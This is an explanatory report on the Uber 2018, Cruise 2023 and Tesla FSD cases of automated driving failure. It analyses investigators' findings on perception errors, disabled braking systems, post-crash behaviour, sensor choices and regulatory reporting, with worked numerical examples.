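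The earlier delay mattered more. Under its own braking limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop, so it could still have stopped if it had begun to brake about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that moment, the system classified Herzberg as a bicycle and predicted that she would continue along the next lane. Because it failed to predict where she was going, it didn't brake while it could still stop within those limits.

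### The Volvo system that Uber had switched off

The XC90 came with factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's test cars switched both off whenever the automated driving system was on. Fortune (2018), reporting on the NTSB's preliminary findings, quotes Uber's explanation that this was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report gives two technical reasons: the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems.

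Volvo simulated how its system would have reacted, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The simulated car braked automatically 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. It avoided her in 17 of the variations, because she had time to walk past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors. Its results also look slightly optimistic given the system's stated limits. According to the NTSB, the system could slow the car by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist, but an impact below 10 mph would have required slowing it by more than 33 mph. Independent tests produced broadly similar results, however. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, re-created the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle. An ordinary XC90 either avoided the dummy or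 slowed substantially before hitting it.

An ordinary Volvo would therefore probably have done better than Uber's test car, even though the test car had more sensors and far more computing equipment. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing its capabilities.

### Reliance on the operator

With the Volvo system off and its own emergency braking restricted, Uber depended on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

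The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react. It calculated that such a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the curve before the crash site. The 1.9-second figure looks cautious, because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left at full speed, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance.

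Visual Expert disputes part of the evidence about what a driver could have seen. Four nights after the crash, a police officer in dark clothing stood in the road with a bicycle while another officer drove towards her at 5 mph and could see her from 637 feet away. Visual Expert points out that when Herzberg was at that spot, the car was only about 320 feet from the point of impact. The test therefore measured visibility in a situation that never occurred, and its driver knew that someone was standing ahead. The criticism is fair, but the NTSB's conclusion depends less on the 637 feet than on the clear line of sight and the street lighting, which its investigators checked at the site, and on the 243 feet that remained when the car left the curve.

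The blog post *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* argues that if the software had alerted the operator when it first recognised the emergency, she could have braked after about half a second and hit Herzberg much more slowly. On the figures above, the impact speed would have been about 24 mph if full braking began after half a second, and 36 mph if it began after a full second. Her response earlier in the trip suggests that half a second is optimistic. When the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, she took control three seconds later, although that was not an emergency.

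People are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures, according to the research the NTSB reviewed, and they get worse at it as the system gets better. Hawley had drawn a similar conclusion about Patriot crews. The Uber operator had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode.

Uber had made the operator's job harder in the autumn of 2017. Its cars used to carry two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did, but the company gave both tasks to a single operator so that it could put more cars on the road. Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever checked those of the operator in the crash. Uber had reason to worry, because the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. It dismissed nine of them.

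### What Uber knew beforehand

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The fleet had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two a passer-by damaged a stationary one. The Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two incidents, one in which it hit a bent bollard that leaned into its lane and one in which the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

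None of these incidents involved hitting a pedestrian, so the crash record contained no warning about jaywalkers. But operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for it. Uber therefore expected jaywalkers, but its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking.

Nobody at Uber had the job of noticing this mismatch. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan, and the head of operations also served as safety manager. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) quotes part of a statement in which Uber expressed regret for the crash and said that it had had safety policies and procedures, though not a formal plan.

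### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking measures against their complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture.

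Two further factors were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Tests found methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood at a level that strongly indicated impairment. The median had signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk, but it also had a brick pattern that looked like a path to where she crossed. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test, and IEEE Spectrum reports that the governor's committee on self-driving vehicles met only twice.

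The order is defensible, because the operator broke a clear rule and an attentive driver would probably have prevented the death. But the findings about Uber, unlike the one about her, apply to every car in its fleet. With a more careful operator, the software would still have been unable to predict a jaywalker's path. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) quotes the NTSB's chairman, who called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

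Prosecutors charged only the operator. They said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court, according to *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), a study of responsibility for AI systems.

### What changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

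The software now kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. It also left the Volvo system on. Within nine months, Uber had resolved the conflict that had been the reason for switching that system off, by moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority.

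Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. Uber said the car would have started to brake more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided her. This is believable, since even under the old limits, the car needed only about 41 metres to stop. But Uber did the test itself, on the case its engineers had studied most closely. The test shows that they fixed this failure but gives little information about other objects that the classifier might be unable to identify.

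The company told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed action suppression. That result comes from cars driving at up to 25 mph, where stopping distances are shorter and the software has more time to check a hazard before it must brake. It does not show that the same settings would have worked at 45 mph, the speed used in the Tempe tests.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require every company testing self-driving vehicles to submit a safety report, and that NHTSA evaluate the reports. Submission was voluntary at the time, and 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB also asked Arizona to review applications before allowing tests. When the NTSB published its findings, 20 months after Herzberg's death, developers could still test in Arizona without such a review, as Uber had.

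## The Cruise robotaxi that misjudged its own collision, 2023

Uber's software failed to predict where a pedestrian was going. Five years later, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath because its software had misjudged where she was.

The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that had been charging for driverless rides since June 2022. In January 2024, Cruise published two investigations it had commissioned (Cruise, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise staff had told regulators. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, draws safety lessons from both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) and recommends assuming that they present Cruise as favourably as possible. Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's analysis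 before releasing it.

### From the first impact to the final stop

The crash happened at 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023. The robotaxi, with nobody aboard, had been waiting at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street at Market Street, with a Nissan in the lane to its left. After the light turned green and both cars set off, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The woman was seriously injured but survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

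The table combines Exponent's timeline with Koopman's. Negative times are before the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses her track and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
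| −0.25 | The software commands braking and a slight turn to the right |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch in its wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. As in the Uber crash, the system worked as designed. The car drove off after its first stop because the system had wrong information about the collision, the woman and its own lane.

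### A frontal impact classified as a side impact

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how severe it was and chose a response based partly on which side of the car had been hit. It determined the side from the object's tracked position just before the impact. By then the woman was so close to the car that its lidar sensors could detect only one of her legs, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The tracked position was wrong, so the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it.

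A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software chose a milder response, an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road.

The software had classified the woman only intermittently before the impact, much as Herzberg's classification had kept changing, but Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did afterwards. When choosing its response, the software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a possible person, so it had allowed for having hit someone when the car drove off. The published report redacts Cruise's reasons for letting the car do this after a side impact. Perhaps its engineers expected a person hit by the side of a car to end up next to it, where driving away would do no harm.

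### Her legs were in the camera image

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the wide-angle camera on the car's left from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them, so the planner had no record of a person there.

Other systems in the car were also affected by her body. The anti-lock brakes activated when the front wheel ran over her. Two seconds after the car moved off again, its traction control activated because her body was resisting the motion. The left rear wheel then turned at a different rate from the others. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software mistook this mismatch for a failed wheel-speed sensor. It stopped the car for that reason, without recognising that anyone was underneath. If it had not stopped then, the car could have travelled up to 100 feet in search of a place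 to pull over, five times as far as it did.

### A lane edge mislabelled on the map

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it did not need to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not treat the position as a suitable place to stop.

Exponent calls the map error a contributing factor and the side-impact classification the root cause. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, but only because it was in the right-hand lane. In the Nissan's lane, the same misclassification would have made it pull over even with a correct map. Koopman adds that map errors are inevitable, so a car should not depend on a correct map to avoid dragging someone.

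### The minimal risk condition

The robotaxi was pulling over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. California's rules define this as a low-risk operating condition that an autonomous vehicle enters automatically when its driving system fails or when a human does not take over on request. Koopman points out that, despite the name, nothing guarantees that the risk is minimal. SAE International's standard describes only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

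A car stopped in traffic is a hazard, so moving it to the roadside usually helps, provided it can move without hurting anyone. Cruise's software judged whether it could by using the same track that had just put the woman in the wrong place. A former self-driving executive quoted by Luu calls such manoeuvres "magic pixie dust". This one was meant to protect people when something had gone wrong, but it relied on accurate perception immediately after a collision, when the sensors' view was at its worst.

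Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car waiting in its lane for 30 seconds has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit by another vehicle, and that such a crash would do as much harm as dragging a person. Moving is then safer only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. No system that has just hit what may be a person and cannot detect what is beneath it could justify that much confidence that nobody is there.

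Cruise wanted its cars out of the way because they had repeatedly blocked streets and emergency vehicles in San Francisco. Koopman suggests that criticism of these blockages may have influenced the design. If so, Cruise reduced a frequent nuisance but created a rare and much more serious danger.

### Keeping track of what the sensors cannot see

Koopman describes the car as acting as though it had "forgotten" a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away. The software had tracked her for more than 30 seconds. When it lost track of her, she was still nearby, and no sensor data suggested that she had left.

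A missing detection is good evidence that nobody is there only if the sensors would have detected a person who was. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the woman is in front of or under the car, and that the sensors would miss her there 80 per cent of the time because the car's own body blocks their view. If they detect nothing, the chance that she is there is still

(0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.88, or 88 per cent.

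On an open road where the sensors miss only 1 per cent of people, detecting no one would reduce the chance that someone is there from 90 to about 8 per cent. These figures are also invented. The Tornado's unanswered radio challenge was weak evidence for the same reason as the missed detection in the Cruise case, since a friendly aircraft could also fail to answer.

Software can keep a lost object in its list and enlarge the area where the object might be as time passes. It removes the object only after the sensors have had a clear view of that area and found it empty. Here the area would have had to grow quickly, because the Nissan was carrying the woman forward much faster than she could walk.

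If the car never deleted records of what it had detected, it might brake for a pedestrian who had walked behind a parked van and into a shop. Developers therefore have to let such records expire in ordinary traffic. There is much less reason to do so after a collision, because the car has already stopped and an outdated record only keeps it there a little longer.

### When a car may move after hitting someone

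Koopman proposes that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it, is unambiguous. If the software cannot establish those positions, the car should wait for a human.

The car would not have had to wait long for human help. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, but it had paused for only a twentieth of a second and was already moving again, so nobody had a chance to intervene. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one operator had seen the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel learned of these operators late and was unable to interview them, so the account is unconfirmed.

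Remote staff can misjudge a crash too. Twenty minutes after this one, Cruise's incident team labelled it a minor collision, and did not raise it to the most serious category until 11:31 pm. A cautious rule should therefore require someone to confirm that nobody is under or against the car, rather than accept a general judgement that the crash looks minor.

Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

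### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

Cruise staff argued that nobody could have foreseen the first impact. In a message after a meeting with regulators, the company's deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, called expecting a car to anticipate such an impact an "insane hypothetical". In its January 2024 statement, published with the two reports, Cruise said that the robotaxi "unavoidably" struck the woman.

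Exponent made a weaker claim, that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But it also listed the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely by requesting full braking 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so a car that waited for her to land would have had no time to detect her and still avoid her. Braking slightly later could still have reduced the force of the impact, although Exponent did not calculate by how much.

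A car that reacted to the Nissan's collision would have had longer. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, which left 2.1 seconds to recognise the danger and begin braking. A human would probably have been too slow, because Exponent allows 2 to 3 seconds for reacting to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second for braking. But 2.1 seconds is a long time for a computer, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's doubt that such a reaction would have helped.

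The software did not use that time because it checked whether the Nissan or the woman would enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other. It could have checked this, since their predicted paths already indicated a possible collision. Braking for every such prediction would cause many needless stops, because drivers usually brake for people in front of them, but slowing down once a vehicle in the next lane has actually hit someone would cause little disruption, because such collisions are so rare.

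Koopman also criticises what the robotaxi did earlier. While the woman was crossing its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and she might have run back when she saw the Nissan. A lower speed would have given the car more time to react.

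### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, a record that gave the company almost no evidence of how the cars would behave after hitting one.

A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed the car had moved after the impact. The company's first press statement, at 12:53 am, left this out, and Quinn Emanuel found that the people who wrote it did not yet know about the movement. At 3:45 am, Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told colleagues in an internal chat that the car had driven on, apparently with the woman underneath. By the end of two meetings that morning, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging. Senior leaders decided not to correct the press statement, and communications staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately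 after hitting the woman.

Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video of the whole crash and answer any questions. Wood played it over his home internet connection, and it froze or went blank in meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed, even though Fenrick had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue" while preparing for the NHTSA meeting. When the video played properly for the city's transport, police and fire officials that afternoon, they noticed the movement and asked about it. According to documents seen by Bloomberg, Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman (Fortune, 2024).

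NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but the DMV did not get a copy until 13 October. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although the agency asks for "post-crash details" on the form.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead them. Cruise sent NHTSA the video on the same day, which counts against a plan to hide the dragging. But Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Some Cruise staff also knew that officials had missed the dragging and did not correct them. After the DMV meeting, Fenrick wrote in a message quoted by Luu that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved". In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal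 investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

### The suspension, the recall and the end of the service

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". Koopman argues that Cruise should have stopped the fleet. The crash sequence was rare, but every car in the fleet ran software that could make the same decision after another collision.

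The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars might not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians and that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover. Koopman considers the poor communication arguably the main cause of the shutdown. But the DMV's first reason concerned the car's behaviour, and would have applied even if Cruise had reported the pullover openly.

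Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the recall notice, the software could make a car pull over when it should stay put, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise said that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary on 2 October. Outsiders cannot tell from this claim about one crash whether the update made the cars better at locating a person underneath them or only changed how they responded to a side impact.

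Vogt and other senior managers left. Cruise cut its workforce by 24 per cent and created the post of chief safety officer. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It moved the work into driver assistance for its own cars.

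## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the Cruise robotaxi, which drove without a human on board, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is, despite its name, Level 2 driver assistance, which a driver must supervise at all times. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and low sun, fog or dust can spoil their images. Tesla therefore added software, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, to recognise spoiled images and warn the driver.

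On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged hit and killed a pedestrian in reduced visibility. NHTSA has been investigating such crashes since October 2024. Its 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, defines the alleged defect as the degradation detection system's failure, in reduced visibility, "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

### Two errors at once

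Suppose a car drives into low sun, and its camera records a white patch where a lorry has stopped. The software leaves the lorry off its list of objects. If it detects the glare, it can still slow the car or call on the driver. But if it treats the white patch as a normal view of an empty road, it makes a second-order error, which is a failure to detect that its information is unreliable. The car then keeps its speed and doesn't alert the driver.

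Uber's software kept changing its label for Herzberg, which left a record of its uncertainty. If the cameras never detect an object, there is no label to change, so the software's output in glare can look as steady as it would for an empty road on a clear day.

Drivers can see fog through the windscreen but not how much it impairs the cameras, so they still need the car to warn them. In its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA suspected that drivers did not realise they were responsible for choosing suitable conditions for FSD. Tesla's publicity may have added to the confusion. In 2026, NHTSA listed 15 public statements and asked whether each implied more capability than FSD has. One was Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Another was a claim by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that it "can operate in all conditions", made in reply to a post saying that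 FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA learned of the first crashes through its Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automation. The table compares two NHTSA documents titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, one from 2024 that opened the investigation and one from 2026 that moved it to the next stage.

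| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Preliminary evaluation (PE24031) | Engineering analysis (EA26002) |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Cars covered | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Alleged defect | Controls fail to react appropriately to reduced visibility | System fails to detect its degraded state and warn the driver |

NHTSA must do an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto. The new definition of the defect is narrower. Tesla could in principle fix the defect with earlier and clearer warnings, even if FSD drove no better in fog.

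In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency also learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

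Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months after the pedestrian's death and one day after reporting that crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. These could include crashes that would still have happened, but with an alert a second earlier. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

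The count of nine may also be too low. To find the relevant crashes, Tesla needs records showing whether FSD was engaged. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying and analysing these crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. In a letter about Tesla's safety figures, Senator Markey's office noted that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits data to Tesla, so some of the worst crashes may never reach its automated records. Separately, NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

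### The seconds before a warning

The July 2026 letter contains 24 requests, and one of them divides the time before a handover into parts. For each condition that makes FSD hand control to the driver, NHTSA wants to know how long passes

- from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged;
- from the first detection until any alert to the driver;
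- from the alert until FSD disengages.

Tesla must also describe any braking or steering that the car does at or before that point.

An invented example shows how much these intervals matter. A car travelling at 60 mph is 150 metres, or 5.6 seconds, from a bank of dust when the dust comes into view. The software recognises the dust after 2 seconds and alerts the driver half a second later. The driver takes another 2.5 seconds to start braking, which is in the middle of the range Exponent allowed for an unexpected hazard at night in the Cruise case. By then, 16 metres remain. Braking at 7 m/s², the car enters the dust at about 50 mph. If the software had recognised the dust after 1 second, the driver would have had 43 metres to brake, and the car would have entered at about 25 mph.

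The driver's reaction is the longest interval in this example. If the car had started to brake as soon as it recognised the dust, even if that took the full 2 seconds, it could have stopped with 45 metres to spare. A sudden stop on a fast road is also dangerous, but the car could at least have slowed down while the driver was reacting. Glare often leaves less time than dust, because a car can come round a bend straight into low sun.

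The driver also has to notice a warning. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A silent yellow message is easy to miss for anyone not looking at the screen, including a driver who is properly watching the road. Tesla may have had a sensible reason for the change, since drivers learn to ignore a chime that sounds at every patch of glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on safety.

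### Listing what the system cannot recognise

The same request ends by requiring Tesla to describe "what, if any, reduced visibility conditions the system cannot recognize". The software cannot produce that list, because it would have to recognise a condition to list it. Tesla's engineers can produce part of the list if they have another way to determine how good the visibility was.

Engineers could have people watch recordings, mark the ones with poor visibility and check whether the software had detected it. They could fit test cars with radar or a visibility meter and look for moments when the cameras reported a clear road and the other instrument did not. If many drivers take over at the same bend at sunset while the software reports no problem, someone should look at the images from that bend. Engineers can also produce fog and dust on a test track and increase the density until the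 detection fails.

NHTSA asked for some of the results that such work would produce. For two versions of the detection software, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, it requested the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and the threshold at which the software reacts. It also asked how many of the training and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust.

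Even complete figures of this kind depend on how accurately people label the recordings. Suppose labellers mark 500 of 10,000 recordings as having poor visibility and the software flags 450 of those, for an apparent detection rate of 90 per cent. Suppose also that another 100 recordings contain thin smoke, which the labellers mistook for an overcast sky and the software also missed. The evaluation would count the software as correct for not flagging those 100. The true detection rate would be 450 out of 600, or 75 per cent, and smoke would not be listed among the conditions the software missed.

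Tesla therefore cannot give a complete answer, but a useful one would list the conditions its engineers know the software misses, explain how they searched for them, and state how often the search still finds a new kind. If the last thousand recordings reviewed contained five new kinds, the list is unfinished. The least believable answer would be that the software misses no conditions, given the crashes NHTSA has already reviewed. Researchers have also built software that tries to detect inputs unlike a network's training data, although it misses some of them.

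### "Radar Saves Us"

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with a forward-facing radar. Tesla began removing the radar in May 2021, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), and some of its engineers reportedly warned Musk that cameras blinded by rain or sun could cause crashes. Tesla developed the degradation detection system during this change.

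During the first stage of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which is not public. NHTSA says it appears "particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception. The agency has since asked for the emails, meeting notes, test records and technical reports behind it.

Electrek, a news site openly critical of Tesla's decision, thinks the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but it is guessing from the title. NHTSA has the document, so its description is better evidence. That description suggests that Tesla had examined the limits of its cameras. It does not show when Tesla's staff wrote the document, whether they recommended keeping radar, or whether later tests changed their minds.

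### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

Musk defends using cameras alone by arguing that a second sensor can make perception worse. He told Electrek's editor that Tesla's camera software is now so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese finance site, reports that he also considers the ambiguity created by conflicting sensors more dangerous than relying on one sensor.

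Whether a conflict between the cameras and the radar causes harm depends on how the software resolves it. Suppose that in glare the cameras miss 10 per cent of stopped cars, the radar misses 5 per cent, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Stopped cars missed | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 10% | Whenever the cameras raise a false alarm |
| Brake if either sensor detects a car | 0.5% | Whenever either sensor raises a false alarm |
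| Brake only if both detect a car | 14.5% | Only when both raise a false alarm together |

Compared with using cameras alone, adding radar makes the car miss more hazards under the last rule and brake needlessly more often under the middle rule. Musk's claim can therefore be true of a particular combination of sensors and software, but not of every combination, because software that weighs each sensor correctly can always ignore a useless one. Musk accepted something close to this when he told Electrek that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but he said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

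A second sensor makes it easier to detect degradation but does not remove the need to, because weighing sensors correctly in glare or fog requires knowing which of them is currently degraded. If the radar shows a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road, one of them must be wrong, and the car has a reason to slow down even before it can tell which. A car with only cameras has to detect a poor view from the poor images themselves. This is often possible, as people can recognise fog by eye, and software can look for washed-out contrast or large areas of pure white. The nine crashes therefore do not prove that a camera-only car can never recognise when its view is poor.

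Car radar uses radio waves a few millimetres long, which pass through fog and most dust far better than light does. Lidar supplies its own light, so it copes better with low sun than a camera does, but fog scatters its laser pulses. Cost was once a strong argument against lidar, but it is a weaker one in China now that units cost on the order of a thousand yuan and are appearing in cars that sell for about 100,000 yuan, according to 试驾备忘录.

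Tesla has continued to rely on cameras alone, describing its approach to autonomy in an investor update as "a camera-only architecture with neural networks" (Tesla, 2025). To handle glare, it uses a feature it calls "direct photon-counting". Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that this feature eliminates the degradation that glare causes, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation.

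The name suggests that the software uses the camera sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture, which could help. For example, a sensor might distinguish 4,096 levels of brightness and a processed picture only 256. A pale lorry at level 3,600 and the sky behind it at 3,900 could then both appear pure white in the picture but remain distinct in the raw data. If the sun is strong enough to push both to the sensor's maximum of 4,095, they become identical in the raw data too. Fog and dust scatter or block light before it reaches the camera, so better measurement of the remaining light can recover only part of what is lost. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results, a list of the cars and software versions that have the feature, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

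### Braking for shadows

Tesla's cars have also made the opposite error, braking for no apparent reason while driver assistance was on. NHTSA opened an inquiry in February 2022 after more than 300 complaints. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) put the number of cars under investigation at 416,000. The agency closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026. By then it covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars and about 25,900 incidents, or roughly one incident for every 27 cars.

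NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes a typical case as a loss of 10 to 20 mph within 1 to 3 seconds, at highway speed with a clear road ahead. In many complaints, the weather was sunny and shadows lay across the road. Losing 10 mph in three seconds is a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², which resembles ordinary slowing. Losing 20 mph in one second would be 8.9 m/s², close to the hardest braking a car can do. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

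Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This is only weak evidence against the argument that radar was the source of the confusion, because complaints also rose when the news media covered the problem or Tesla announced a recall. Tesla released software updates aimed at the braking in February and March 2022, and incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the inquiry because the demonstrated hazard was low, but stated that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

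Raising the threshold for braking would also have reduced these incidents, but caused more missed detections. No public evidence shows that Tesla did this, but NHTSA is checking for it in the visibility investigation. It has asked Tesla to describe every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, with error counts and any trade-offs that Tesla observed.

Needless braking looks like a much smaller problem when its 25,900 incidents without a crash are compared with nine crashes and one death. The comparison somewhat understates the risk, because a needless slowdown is harmless only while the driver behind keeps enough distance.

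### What nine crashes can show

In the nine crashes, FSD stayed engaged on public roads in ordinary glare, fog or dust without warning the driver in time. The crashes show, without mileage figures, that this failure happens, which is enough to refute a claim that FSD can cope with all conditions. Because many cars share the same software, the crashes also give NHTSA a reason to look beyond the nine cars involved.

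The nine crashes do not show how often the failure happens, because the rate depends on how many miles Teslas drove on FSD in poor visibility. Nine crashes would be 0.9 per million miles if they drove 10 million such miles, but 0.009 per million if they drove a billion. The figure of 3.2 million cars does not show mileage, because NHTSA counts every car in which anyone has ever activated FSD.

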